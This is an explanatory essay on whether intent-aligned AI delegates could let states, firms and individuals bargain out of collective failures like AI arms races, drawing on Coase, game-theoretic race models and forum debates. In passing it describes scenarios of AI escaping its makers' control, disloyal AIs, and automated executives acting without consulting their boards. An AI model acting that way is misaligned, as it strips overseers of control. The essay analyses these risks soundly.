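# The argument that intent-aligned AI lets humanity bargain and coordinate its way to good outcomes

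## Intent alignment, bargaining and collective failure

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Most alignment research deals with one system and whoever operates it. If that research succeeds, many people, companies and governments would each have a capable AI working faithfully for them, but their interests would still conflict. Some researchers expect that people could use such systems to negotiate agreements on shared dangers, including arms races. Others expect competition to lead to outcomes that nobody wanted, however faithful the systems are. Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, the best-known defenders of the hopeful view, hold it with reservations.

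### What intent alignment covers

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) defines an AI as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property "intent alignment", which distinguishes it from broader uses of "alignment".

The key word is "trying". Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who works as hard as possible to do what the employer wants. Such an assistant can misread an instruction or overlook a harmful side effect and still be aligned. If an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator really prefers oranges, Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour because the AI was trying to do what the operator wanted. Knowing the operator better would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. An aligned AI could even build an unaligned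 one by mistake.

Intent alignment does not guarantee that an AI will negotiate competently or that its operator wants something good. Christiano deliberately defined it this narrowly because he thought working out which thing is right was less urgent and would probably need different techniques. He also called the definition extremely imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine learning system, and "what the operator wants" is even harder to define.

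The economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit pressed on the gap between what an operator wants and what is good for everyone else. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, separated "direct" alignment, with the goals of whoever operates the system, from "social" alignment, with the goals of everyone it affects. In one of their examples a developer called Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. It sharply increases political polarisation. Mark finds out and carries on. The system is doing what its operator wants, and the harm falls on other people, who never agreed to it and get no compensation. Economists call such an effect an externality. (Direct alignment is a little more demanding than Christiano's notion. Korinek and Balwit count a hiring filter that picks up a racial bias its developer was trying to avoid as a failure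 of direct alignment, where Christiano would want to know whether the fault lay in the system's aims or its abilities.)

The principal, a term from economics, is the person, company or government for whom an AI acts. An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates or decides for its principal, and it is loyal if it serves only that principal's interests. A delegate is of little use without room for its own judgement, but Korinek and Balwit point out that this freedom causes trouble when the delegate and its principal are misaligned. Suppose, though, that everyone has a loyal, perfectly aligned delegate, as Mark did.

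### A race that neither side wants

A collective failure is an outcome that nearly everyone involved thinks is worse than another they could have reached together. It can happen even when no one is wicked or stupid. For example, two states might each be deciding whether to race ahead with powerful AI or hold back while safety research catches up. The numbers below represent how good each outcome is for each state, with state A's number first.

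| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

States A and B each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A therefore gains one point by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both held back. Talking alone does not solve this, because a state that believes the other's promise to hold back still gains a point by breaking its own. An enforceable contract could change the payoffs, if the states had a way to make one.

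Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The 4 for racing alone is the "temptation", the 3 is the "reward" for joint restraint, the 1 is the "punishment", and the 0 is the "sucker's payoff". A prisoner's dilemma requires the payoffs to rank in that order. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with a different ranking, in which the temptation is 2.4, the punishment 2 and the reward only 1. Unsafe development still beats safe development in every round, but two unsafe players also do better in that round than two safe ones. The game becomes a dilemma only over the whole race, and only once the chance that unsafe play makes a player lose everything passes about 13 per cent. Two governments that sincerely put the danger below such a threshold would see no collective failure in racing, though they might be terribly mistaken about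 the risk.

The real race may or may not match the table, but the worry behind it is current. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable systems, and the heads of rival American firms soon voiced support. The obstacle, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is that each firm may expect that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

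*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma in which each one's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. An economy that pauses alone therefore always loses security, and safety falls to the lowest viable level. The formula has no term for a disaster that harms both sides, and adding one changes the answer a good deal.

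*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states that either pause, which is safe, or race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends partly on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the prize for winning. When the states are close rivals and rate the catastrophe as fairly mild, both race, and no other outcome is stable. Only some of these cases are prisoner's dilemmas. If the states rate the catastrophe as worse, joint pausing and joint racing can both be stable, and each state's choice depends on what it expects of the other. If they rate it as bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest. In another case, the leader pauses while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

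Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern with a different model. Two profit-seeking firms continuously choose their speed, and both risk disaster whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level of safety. Of the two simple strategies the paper compares, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, only pacing is when the risk is high, and either can be in between. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China, but the model is about firms.

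Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, is a "trust dilemma". In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. A state therefore races only if it fears that the other will. They choose such payoffs because a technology powerful enough to justify a race would also be powerful enough to provoke a war, escape its makers' control or wreck the political system of the country that built it.

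In a trust dilemma, an agreement only has to reassure each side that the other is complying, which inspection can do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state wants to race even when it can see that its rival is holding back, so the agreement also has to remove the incentive to cheat. Which dilemma governments face depends on how serious their leaders think the danger is, and leaders can misjudge it.

### Bargains and what they cost

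A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Going from joint racing to joint restraint is one, since each state gains 2 points. Going from A racing alone to joint restraint is not, because A drops from 4 points to 3. But B gains 3 points, so if the points were money, B could pay A 2 to hold back. A would then have 5 and B would have 1, and both would be better off than if A raced alone.

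The economist Ronald Coase described this sort of bargain in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He imagined a farmer with a field that costs $10 to cultivate and yields a crop worth $12. A neighbour's cattle destroy $3 worth of the crop, and the law makes the neighbour pay for it, so the farmer still clears $2 a year. The neighbour would pay anything under $3 to have the field left idle, and the farmer would accept anything over $2, so they strike a deal and the field goes out of use. Together they are better off, since they were spending $10 to bring in $9 of undamaged crop.

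Coase then removed the cattle-raiser's liability and found that the herd stayed the same size. In his figures, the third steer destroys a further $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping that steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not, keeping it means turning down the $3 that the farmer would pay him to get rid of it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it earns him more than $3. Liability changes who pays whom, but bargaining leads to the same use of the land and cattle.

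The general point became known as the Coase theorem. If bargaining cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, the parties would reach an efficient deal whoever held the rights to begin with. The economist George Stigler named the theorem and gave its first formal statement in 1966. Later versions listed by FindLaw add that the parties must be rational and that no law may prevent them from bargaining. Applied to the race, the theorem implies that the right to race would affect only who paid whom. The two states would agree to hold back whether A alone, B alone or both had that right, because holding back gives them 6 points between them, the highest total in the table.

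Bargaining has transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them, and checking and enforcing the agreement. Coase called the assumption that they are zero "very unrealistic" and thought they were often high enough to prevent deals that would otherwise go through. He allowed that government regulation might well do better than private bargains when a harm affects a large number of people. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) described the theorem as a stepping stone towards studying economies where transactions are costly. The theorem implies that when a good deal fails to happen, economists should look for the transaction costs that prevented it.

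Two states in an arms race already know who the other party is and have diplomats who can negotiate. Inspecting each other's laboratories and punishing a breach are much harder, and no court has the authority to decide who has a right to build what.

Efficiency is also a weaker standard than it sounds. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no Pareto improvement on it remains. If the states can make no payments to each other, A racing alone is efficient even though B gets zero, because every other square in the table leaves A worse off. Side payments rule that outcome out because they let the states share the larger total, but they leave open how the total gets shared. The farmer could settle for $2.01 or hold out for $2.99. Coase said that the payment in such a bargain would depend on how shrewd the two were as bargainers, and he set "questions of equity apart" when he wrote that only clear rights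 and predictable courts matter in a world of costless transactions. How much each side gets also depends heavily on what it would have if the talks failed. An efficient deal that is better than no deal for everyone who signs it can therefore still give nearly all the gain to one party.

In this argument, AI lowers transaction costs. Obadia (2026), writing for the British research agency ARIA, describes AI agents as "faithful representatives" that could find partners, negotiate and verify on people's behalf at little cost, and argues that AI is already collapsing the costs Coase identified. The economics chapter *The Coasean Singularity?* also expects agents acting for human principals to greatly reduce transaction costs in digital markets. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity, imagines every person having a tireless AI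 advocate. He thinks these advocates could resolve through bargaining many conflicts that societies now leave to regulators. These forecasts fit a neighbourhood dispute more easily than an arms race, but the general form of the optimistic argument applies them to both.

If each AI system is trying to do what its own principal wants, then people, companies and states will all have capable delegates that can find, negotiate and police agreements far more easily than humans can today. Nearly everyone involved in a collective failure would give something up to avoid it, so people with such delegates can bargain their way out. If intent alignment were solved, people could therefore resolve most of the remaining problems by agreement.

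## The case that loyal AI advisers would steer their principals away from disaster

Much of this argument first appeared in the comments under a post on the forum LessWrong. The post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, was published in March 2021 by Andrew Critch, a researcher interested in how companies and nations race to develop AI. It contains several stories in which AI wipes out humanity although no single person or machine is the cause. In the main story, automated companies trade with one another until people can no longer stop them. Critch thought the stories were a reason to do more research on bargaining, fairness and cooperation among many parties.

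Some readers replied that the stories made sense only if the AI systems had failed the people they worked for, and to make that case they described what loyal systems would do instead. They wrote of "single-single" or "one-to-one" alignment, meaning that one AI is aligned with one principal, which is roughly the same as intent alignment.

### What a loyal chief executive would do

Christiano asked Critch to explain the decisions of one of the automated chief executives. If the executive was loyal to the shareholders and knew that the economy was on course to kill them, Christiano could not see why it would fail to discuss this openly with the board. If competition had trapped every firm in the industry, a loyal system would have even more reason to explain the problem, since it would need people's help to get out. In Critch's story, food, water and oxygen run short while the factories get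 what they need. Christiano expected loyal systems to work as hard to secure oxygen for people as they did to secure electricity for factories.

Christiano argued that a loyal executive could build up resources in much the same way as its rivals and still let the shareholders decide what to do with them. He therefore questioned the objection that an executive that spends money on people would lose to one that does not. He took the risk of war between rival blocs more seriously, and thought people should be working out what treaties they, or aligned machines acting for them, would want in order to prevent it.

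Critch answered that the conversation with the board would never happen. Each board would already have told its executive to act without checking in, because meetings slowed the company down, and each would wish the other boards would stop doing the same. Another commenter asked why the executives would accept this. One could bring its board a plan for getting every firm out of the trap, then take it to the other companies, where many executives would be working on something similar. The commenter wondered why such loyal systems would not invent the bargaining methods that Critch wanted people to develop in advance.

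Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, gave a more general reason to expect that they would. She understood Critch to be arguing that making a system more aligned makes it somewhat less capable, so systems that cannot cooperate will either go out of business or give up alignment to keep pace, whereas cooperative systems could strike deals that let all of them stay aligned. On this account, firms would want cooperative systems if they knew how to build them, so research on building them would prevent the catastrophe. Kosoy saw merit in this argument but thought it left out a shortcut, since people who have a loyal AI can have it design a cooperative one.

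She added that an uncooperative AI would have an incentive to make itself cooperative even if it thought its peers were unlikely to do the same. In the race between states A and B, suppose A's delegate becomes a conditional cooperator, which holds back only when it recognises another delegate of the same kind. If B's delegate has not changed, A races as before and still gets 1. If B's delegate has changed too, both hold back and A gets 3. Changing might therefore raise A's payoff by 2 and cannot lower it, however unlikely it is that B has changed.

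The calculation depends on the delegates recognising each other correctly. If A's delegate mistakes a racer for a cooperator, A holds back alone and gets 0 instead of 1. When few delegates have changed, most of those A's delegate meets will be racers, so even a modest error rate could wipe out the gain.

Kosoy claimed only that solving intent alignment would plausibly take care of cooperation, and she thought the question needed more research. She also named cases where loyalty might not be enough. AIs serving different users might fall into a tragedy of the commons, in which each one's sensible choices ruin something they all depend on, and designers might have to build them in particular ways to prevent it. Loyal systems might also have to compete with disloyal ones already in use, and she suspected that the only remedy was to give aligned AI a significant head start.

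### Warning the governments that could force a slowdown

Carl Shulman's argument focuses more on governments than on company boards, and it assumes less about the AI systems. It assumes alignment works just well enough that a government's own AI will not blatantly lie to it about the coming extermination of humanity. Superintelligent advisers would then warn the leaders of the major powers about the possible consequences of conflict or unregulated AI havens, including the leaders' own deaths. Inside each country, the advisers would help the government detect and suppress any AI company or AI product that tried to overthrow it. Internationally, only a handful of governments would have to agree.

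Shulman used economic output to show how few they were. As of 2021, he put GDP at over $20 trillion for the United States, over $40 trillion for the United States, its NATO allies and Japan combined, over $14 trillion for China, and over $130 trillion for the world. On those figures, the US-led group and China produced about two fifths of world output. Their real share was larger, because the world figure seems to adjust for price differences between countries and the national ones do not. At market exchange rates, the world economy was under $100 trillion, and they produced well over half of it. Shulman noted that the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated.

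He concluded that these powers are few enough to bargain with one another, and strong enough to make large sacrifices for caution while staying ahead of smaller rivals. They already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers, in AI or in weapons of mass destruction, before the superpowers could prevent it.

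Shulman expected leaders to treat the danger as they treat nuclear war. He contrasted this with climate change, where governments that cut emissions largely protect other people. The comparison with nuclear war holds if leaders see the danger as close and personal. If an honest adviser can report at most a modest risk spread over decades, the leaders' position is closer to the climate case. A commenter made that point in 2025, describing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a kind of oracle that governments already have and whose warnings they do not act on enough.

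Critch asked Shulman how confident he was and offered his own estimates. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that, this century, two or more cultures would race to the bottom on control of their technology until it caused human extinction, and at most about a 3 per cent chance that a single system would take over the world. Shulman did not give a percentage. He wrote that even with aligned advisers on both sides, the two great powers could still ruin the world by "knowingly taking gargantuan risks", though he thought they probably would not. He found it hard to imagine competition between company boards causing extinction without an extreme failure of one-to-one alignment, in governments as well as in companies. He thought reasonably effective one-to-one alignment would "eliminate a supermajority of the risk".

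That estimate is a judgement and isn't based on a model. It also concerns the kind of risk Critch described, in which people lose control of AI. A war that two governments knowingly enter is part of the risk that Shulman thought would remain.

### An AI representative for everyone

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, drew on the same argument in 2025 when he commented on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit, Duvenaud and colleagues. They had argued that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without any AI revolt. They did not think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would be enough to prevent this. Greenblatt doubted that it would happen if researchers solved alignment and aligned systems cost little more than unaligned ones. He cited Kosoy and Christiano for the reasoning, and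 said he had not read the paper in detail.

Greenblatt expected people to ask their AIs what would happen under various ways of running a company or a government, and to reject any that the AIs thought would leave humans powerless. He allowed that problems that require coordination might be different. But he thought self-interest would be the main safeguard, because shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their power. He considered them too savvy to put an AI in charge of an organisation and order it to serve the organisation's mission instead of its owners. If a few organisations went astray anyway, everyone else could take them to court. He stressed that this part of his case did not rely on coordination.

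Greenblatt's confidence that people could compete successfully without coordinating drew on an older idea, that any group with a capable and loyal AI can copy, or "steal", whatever strategy an unaligned AI is using. Christiano, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), imagined that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and that humans control the rest, split into 99 groups that are each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, which would leave humans with 99 per cent. Christiano credited the reasoning to Jessica Taylor. He also discussed ways this might fail, for instance because people care about many things besides influence over the distant future.

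One critic of Greenblatt's comment offered a counterexample. Two teams of humans and AIs compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same order but adds that the humans must stay in charge. The critic predicted that Team A would survive but its humans would lose power.

Greenblatt answered that if alignment is solved, B's AI can pursue power just as A's can and still defer to its humans on how that power is ultimately used. He then worked through an example with two companies, where B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If alignment doesn't slow B down, B wins about half the time. If alignment is still unsolved and B pauses for a month to work on it, B stays in front only if it began more than a month ahead, a 2 in 6 chance. He gave that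 month's work even odds of success, so the chance that B wins with its humans in control falls to 1 in 6. Greenblatt saw this as a one-time setback, while he thought the critic expected a permanent one. The setback is still large, which shows how much his argument depends on alignment taking little time.

A few months after the paper came out, Greenblatt (2025) turned the argument into a proposal in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*. The "intelligence curse" is the worry that most people will lose their power, or even die, once their labour is no longer valuable. Greenblatt suggested giving every human an aligned AI representative that could compete with other people's. It would advise its principal and follow their instructions. It would invest their money as well as anyone else's AI could, and it would notice if shareholders were about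 to lose control of a company or if voters were about to lose control of a democracy. It would also point out when its principal seemed to be making a mistake by their own standards, unless they asked it not to.

Greenblatt wanted rules or norms requiring AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models, so that many firms could compete to offer the representative most loyal to its user. He thought aligned representatives would mostly solve the problem if people got them before losing the power the representatives were meant to help them use.

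Greenblatt wrote the post in about an hour and a half and hedged it heavily. He was unsure whether good advisers would arrive before much of the damage was done. He also doubted that everyone would lose power, though he thought it quite plausible that a small group would end up with most of it.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that representatives would help at the margin, but he expected companies and states to have more powerful ones. Duvenaud called Greenblatt's original objection a good one and thought the main question was how hard it is to coordinate a way out of a trap. If it is easy, people might be fine, but if it is hard, they might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open".

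### The argument in six premises

Between them, these writers supply an argument with six premises:

1. Each principal's AI is loyal, can see a collective disaster coming, and gives its principal an honest warning.
2. The disaster is worse, by their own lights, for nearly everyone involved than some other outcome they could reach together.
3. The AIs can find a deal that leads to a better outcome.
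4. The deal can bind the people who make it.
5. The principals authorise it.
6. There is time to do all this before the disaster becomes unavoidable.

A loyal AI adviser can warn of a disaster only if it foresees it. In 2021 a commenter gave Shulman an example in which leaders hand military decisions to AIs that they wrongly believe to be good at making them. The AIs recommend threats that are carried out automatically, the leaders agree, and a war begins that moves too fast for anyone to stop. Both the leaders and the AIs think throughout that they are doing the best for their own side.

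Shulman doubted that governments would irreversibly hand so much control to such incompetent systems. He expected an AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction to be reasonably good at forecasting the risk of doing so. Bargaining could still break down and end in mutual destruction, but the AI should have told its principal the odds beforehand. The commenter was less sure, because leaders might see their systems excel in other fields and assume they were good at this too.

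A credible warning could sometimes avert disaster without any deal. In the race model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, states that rate the catastrophe as bad enough pause out of self-interest, so an adviser who convinced leaders that they had underrated the damage could end the race. Shulman's claim that leaders would act to save their own lives relies on something similar. But if leaders have overrated the danger, an honest adviser has to report that too, and a state that was holding back might start to race.

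When a warning is not enough, the AIs have to reach an agreement, and Christiano conceded that an aligned system "isn't automatically successful at bargaining". His side expects bargaining skill to come with general ability. Shulman, for example, saw little need for specialised research on how AIs interact, because smart aligned systems could do that research themselves. Duvenaud was unsure whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, and called this the empirical crux.

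The 2021 commenters wrote less about enforcement. Shulman relied on the great powers' ability to force a slowdown on everyone else, but that does not explain what would make those powers keep their promises to one another. Companies face a different obstacle in antitrust law, which Critch mentioned as a reason boards fail to bargain their way out of a race.

Principals also have to accept what their advisers recommend. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Shulman discussed how credible AI advisers could have helped governments to avoid COVID-19. One of his examples was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid in advance for the mass production of vaccines. It was large by historical standards, but Shulman thought that spending at least ten times as much would have been worthwhile. He said that European countries that haggled over prices lost $10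 or $100 for every dollar they saved. However, governments had plenty of good human advice during the pandemic, so the example supports his case only if leaders would trust an AI more than they trusted those experts.

In the comments on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, drew the opposite lesson from the pandemic. American rules at first prevented many people from getting tested. Byrnes imagined half of the officials asking their AIs how to allow testing and the other half asking how to follow the letter of the law and avoid embarrassment, in which case the ban might well survive. He thought a treaty to stop a race could fail in the same way if half of the decision-makers let their AIs negotiate and the rest thought the idea was stupid. People who ignore advice about a race can keep it going for everyone, so the harm spreads further than when they ignore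 advice about their own savings.

Timing may be the weakest point of Shulman's version. He thought the more important coordination problems come early, between humans, while companies are still developing the systems. Superintelligent advisers would not yet exist to help. In the same interview he argued that a pause in AI development would achieve much more if it came later, and that a voluntary pause taken too soon might use up the willingness to pause when it mattered most. Anyone persuaded by this has a reason to keep developing AI until the advisers are good, which makes it more important that their warning comes in time.

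If each of the six premises had an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 53 per cent. The premises are probably not independent. An adviser capable enough to foresee a disaster is also more likely to find a good deal and a way to enforce it. However, a government slow to trust its adviser would lose both the deal and the time to make another.

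### Avoiding catastrophe and getting a good outcome

Christiano, Shulman and Greenblatt argued mostly that people would avoid catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A stronger version of the argument is that the outcome would be good and fair for people in general.

Christiano made the distinction in 2021, in reply to Critch's remark that many people already feel used by their employers. Christiano agreed that the economy serves owners, managers and skilled workers better than it serves the typical line worker, and called this an important complaint. But he did not see how it pointed to a Pareto improvement, which is what loyal AIs would be looking for. A rich shareholder's AI has no reason to give up the shareholder's advantage just because it is unfair.

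Greenblatt's version of the weaker conclusion still allows for very bad outcomes. He found it "pretty plausible" that more than half of all people would die in conflicts during a period of explosive AI progress, even without misalignment. He called this very bad but did not count it as total disempowerment, because some humans would still be in control. He also accepted that power might be extremely unequal and that industry might destroy most of the biosphere.

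Greenblatt did think it would be easy for the people in control to keep everyone else alive, since feeding all of humanity costs about 1 per cent of the world's output. Another commenter objected that keeping people as comfortable as they are now would take closer to 100 per cent of today's output, though that share would fall as the economy grew. Greenblatt said he was claiming only that physical survival is cheap, and that the typical person should not find his view reassuring.

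The weaker conclusion also requires fewer people to agree. A few governments could settle on a slowdown that saves everyone's life without asking most people what they want. A fair outcome would also require ordinary people to have capable representatives and something to bargain with. A commenter on Greenblatt's post asked what a representative could do for a menial worker who was hopelessly outclassed by robots and had no resources to offer. Greenblatt had wanted people to negotiate while they still had power, perhaps on their AIs' advice.

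## Personal AI advocates and cheap bargaining

Shulman and Greenblatt mostly wanted AIs to warn and advise people. In the market version of the argument, people's AIs also constantly trade with one another over matters too small for humans to negotiate, such as a neighbour's leaf blower or a lorry's exhaust fumes. Krier gives the fullest account of how this would work. He thinks governments use blunt rules because the people affected have never been able to find one another and agree on something better. He also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that planners cannot know what each household wants, because people reveal much of what they want only through their choices.

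### How Krier's bargains would work

An advocate must first learn what its user wants. Krier expects it to do this through long conversations, settings that the user adjusts, and continued learning as the user changes. It might learn that the user tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, or would share a car to work if that added less than ten minutes. He admits that it would never understand the user perfectly. To protect privacy, he suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

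The advocate then puts prices on harms. Krier imagines a user whose child has asthma. Her agent charges diesel lorries a fee to enter the street, and each lorry's agent works out whether to pay or go round. If a neighbour goes into labour and needs to get to hospital quickly, everyone's agents drop their fees to zero, or even pay her to come through. Krier once lived in a part of London that closed its roads to cars at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local shops. Under his scheme, taxis could buy the right to cut through.

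Some harms affect many people at once, so the agents also have to form coalitions. In Krier's example, a factory wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents. The residents' agents instantly form a coalition and name a single price for accepting the pollution.

When a deal needs everyone's consent, each person can hold out for more. For example, one homeowner might demand an absurd sum from a developer who wants to put up an ugly building. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, every homeowner gets the same payment. Krier argues that homeowners would do best to be honest, because an inflated figure might prevent the deal and could not increase their own payment.

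Whether that last part is true depends on how the software sets the common price, which Krier leaves open. Suppose three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $50,000. If all three must agree and all get the same price, it has to be $50,000. The third owner can then get more by asking for $60,000, as long as the developer is willing to pay $180,000 in total. Even if the third owner asks for only $50,000, a building worth $100,000 to the developer would not go ahead, because the developer would have to pay $150,000, although $80,000 would be enough to compensate all three owners. Paying each owner their own figure would solve that problem, but then all three would have a reason to exaggerate.

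Krier's second safeguard is a tax based on an idea from the economist Arnold Harberger. Owners regularly pay a percentage of the value they claim for their property. At 1 per cent a year, claiming $10 million for a house worth $500,000 would cost $100,000 a year instead of $5,000. This discourages bluffing, but someone who sincerely would not leave for less than $10 million would pay the same tax. Krier also wants any group that vetoes a project to compensate the people harmed by the veto, such as tenants who end up paying higher rents.

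He says institutions like the club can be voluntary. But a homeowner who plans to hold out for a fortune has little reason to join a club that would tax the attempt. Somebody would have to make them join, and the arrangement would then start to look like local government.

Krier relies on reputation and automated escrow to settle deals. No one would sue over a lorry's fee, since the lawsuit would cost far more. In escrow, a neutral party holds the money and releases it once the terms are met. This works well for deals like the lorry's, where a sensor can detect whether it came down the street, but much less well for a promise to "keep the noise reasonable."

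Krier proposes that agents settle commercial matters by what people will pay, and questions of community values by giving everyone an equal vote. His example of a community value is the character of a neighbourhood, yet in the case of the ugly building the developer buys the homeowners' consent. Somebody has to decide which method applies, and that decision could determine the outcome before any bargaining starts.

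### Whom the advocate serves

Krier limits the advocate's loyalty to its user, and describes the arrangement as three nested layers. The outermost is the law, which forbids an agent to help its user commit fraud, attack a hospital's computers or obtain materials for a biological weapon. The next is the company that provides the agent, which can set its own terms and refuse topics it considers harmful. At the centre is the user, for whom the agent advocates tirelessly within the other two limits.

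The optimistic argument assumes intent alignment, whereas Krier expects competition to produce most of it. He expects users to abandon agents that serve them badly, since switching providers would be very easy. He doesn't think anyone will ever "solve" alignment once and for all.

This depends on users noticing when an agent is disloyal. A tenant whose agent negotiates a rent of $1,500 will not know that a more loyal agent would have got $1,450. It also depends on businesses agreeing to deal with customers' own agents. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Peyman Shahidi and four co-authors contrast these "bring-your-own" agents with "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform's own agent may work better because it has access to the platform's data, but it may also steer the user towards whatever the platform wants to sell. Some platforms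 already use lawsuits and terms of service to keep outside agents away from their content.

In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, his published response to the chapter, Rothschild accepts that AI could make communication between agents almost free, but he thinks large platforms could block or capture much of the gain. Platforms profit from making it hard for customers to leave, so they might restrict which agents can talk to one another and keep a disproportionate share of the benefits. If so, companies are keeping some transaction costs in place deliberately, and more capable agents will not remove them.

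### A factory and 10,000 residents

Suppose a factory gains $4 million from emissions that cost each of 10,000 residents $500. The total harm is $5 million, so stopping the emissions would make the factory and the residents $1 million better off in total. If the law lets the factory pollute, the residents can pay it to stop. Any payment between $4 million and $5 million ($400 to $500 per resident) would benefit both sides.

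The $1 million surplus comes to $100 a head. If the time and fees needed to reach a deal cost each resident more than $100, as a lost day's wages easily could, bargaining costs more than it gains and the factory carries on. If AI agents bring the cost down to $1 a head, bargaining costs $10,000 in total and leaves $990,000 to share. The factory's profits and the residents' health are the same as before, but the deal is now worth making. Cheap bargaining matters most for harms like this one, which are modest for each person and spread over many people.

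However, a resident who refuses to pay still breathes the clean air. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argued that economists had not taken the word "voluntary" seriously enough. People first choose whether to take part, and then only the participants bargain with one another.

We can apply their two stages to the factory. Suppose that joining the talks costs $1, that the factory will accept $4 million, and that the residents who join split the bill equally. Those residents will pay for clean air if it is worth at least $4 million to them as a group, which takes 8,000 people. The table shows how one resident's gain or loss depends on how many others join.

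| Other residents who join | If this resident joins | If this resident stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 9,999 | gains $99 | gains $500 |
| 7,999 | loses $1 | gains nothing |
| Fewer than 7,999 | loses $1 | gains nothing |

In every row, the resident does better by staying out. When 7,999 others join, the resident's participation makes the deal possible, but each of the 8,000 then pays $500 for air worth $500 and loses the $1 spent on the talks. A perfectly loyal advocate would therefore advise its user to stay out. If every advocate did the same, the factory would keep polluting.

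If joining were free, the middle row would be a tie, and a deal among exactly 8,000 people could hold. Dixit and Olson found the same problem in their own model, where outcomes ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs ruled out the efficient one. For the factory, a few cents per person would be enough to prevent the deal. Even if its price were slightly different, the smallest group able to pay would have less than $500 to spare, since otherwise it could manage with one member fewer. Split among about 8,000 people, that is at most about 6 cents each. Cutting the cost of joining from $100 to $1 therefore makes the deal worthwhile for the residents as a group but still gives no individual a reason to join.

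Real people are less calculating than Dixit and Olson's model assumes. When Hong and Lim (2016) ran the two-stage game as a laboratory experiment, the results fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson had predicted, particularly in larger groups. Whether this supports the optimistic argument depends on whether AI delegates copy their users' willingness to contribute or calculate their users' self-interest more strictly.

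There are also theoretical ways out. In some later bargaining models, the talks reopen whenever someone has stayed out, and everyone joins as long as the talks are unlikely to break down for good. AI agents could reopen talks far more often than people could. The residents could also agree that no one pays unless everyone does, if they can be trusted to walk away when someone refuses. Or the town could tax everyone $400 and pay the factory itself. The tax is simple, but it is compulsory, and Krier's scheme was supposed to make compulsory measures less necessary.

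Krier's 10,000 residents face the opposite problem. The factory has to pay them, so no one can collect the payment without signing, but any of them can refuse to sign and hold out for more money. Krier's pooled offer and tax are aimed at these holdouts. Neither would make anyone contribute in a town where the factory has the right to pollute.

### Markets for the agents to bargain in

The agents discussed so far knew whom to bargain with and what form a deal should take. Imas and Krishnan tested what happens when AI agents have to organise their own trade. Each agent started with one good, wanted a different one, and could take one action per round. If an agent with chickens wants apples, the agent with apples may not want chickens, so getting the right good can take several swaps.

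One-to-one barter worked with only a few agents, but with 8 to 12 of them, fewer than half of the trades succeeded. A central planner helped slightly. Letting the agents issue IOUs helped less than Imas and Krishnan had hoped, and the IOUs never came to be used as money, although the models could explain in conversation why money would be useful. When the researchers set up an exchange where agents could post bids and offers in money, every trade succeeded.

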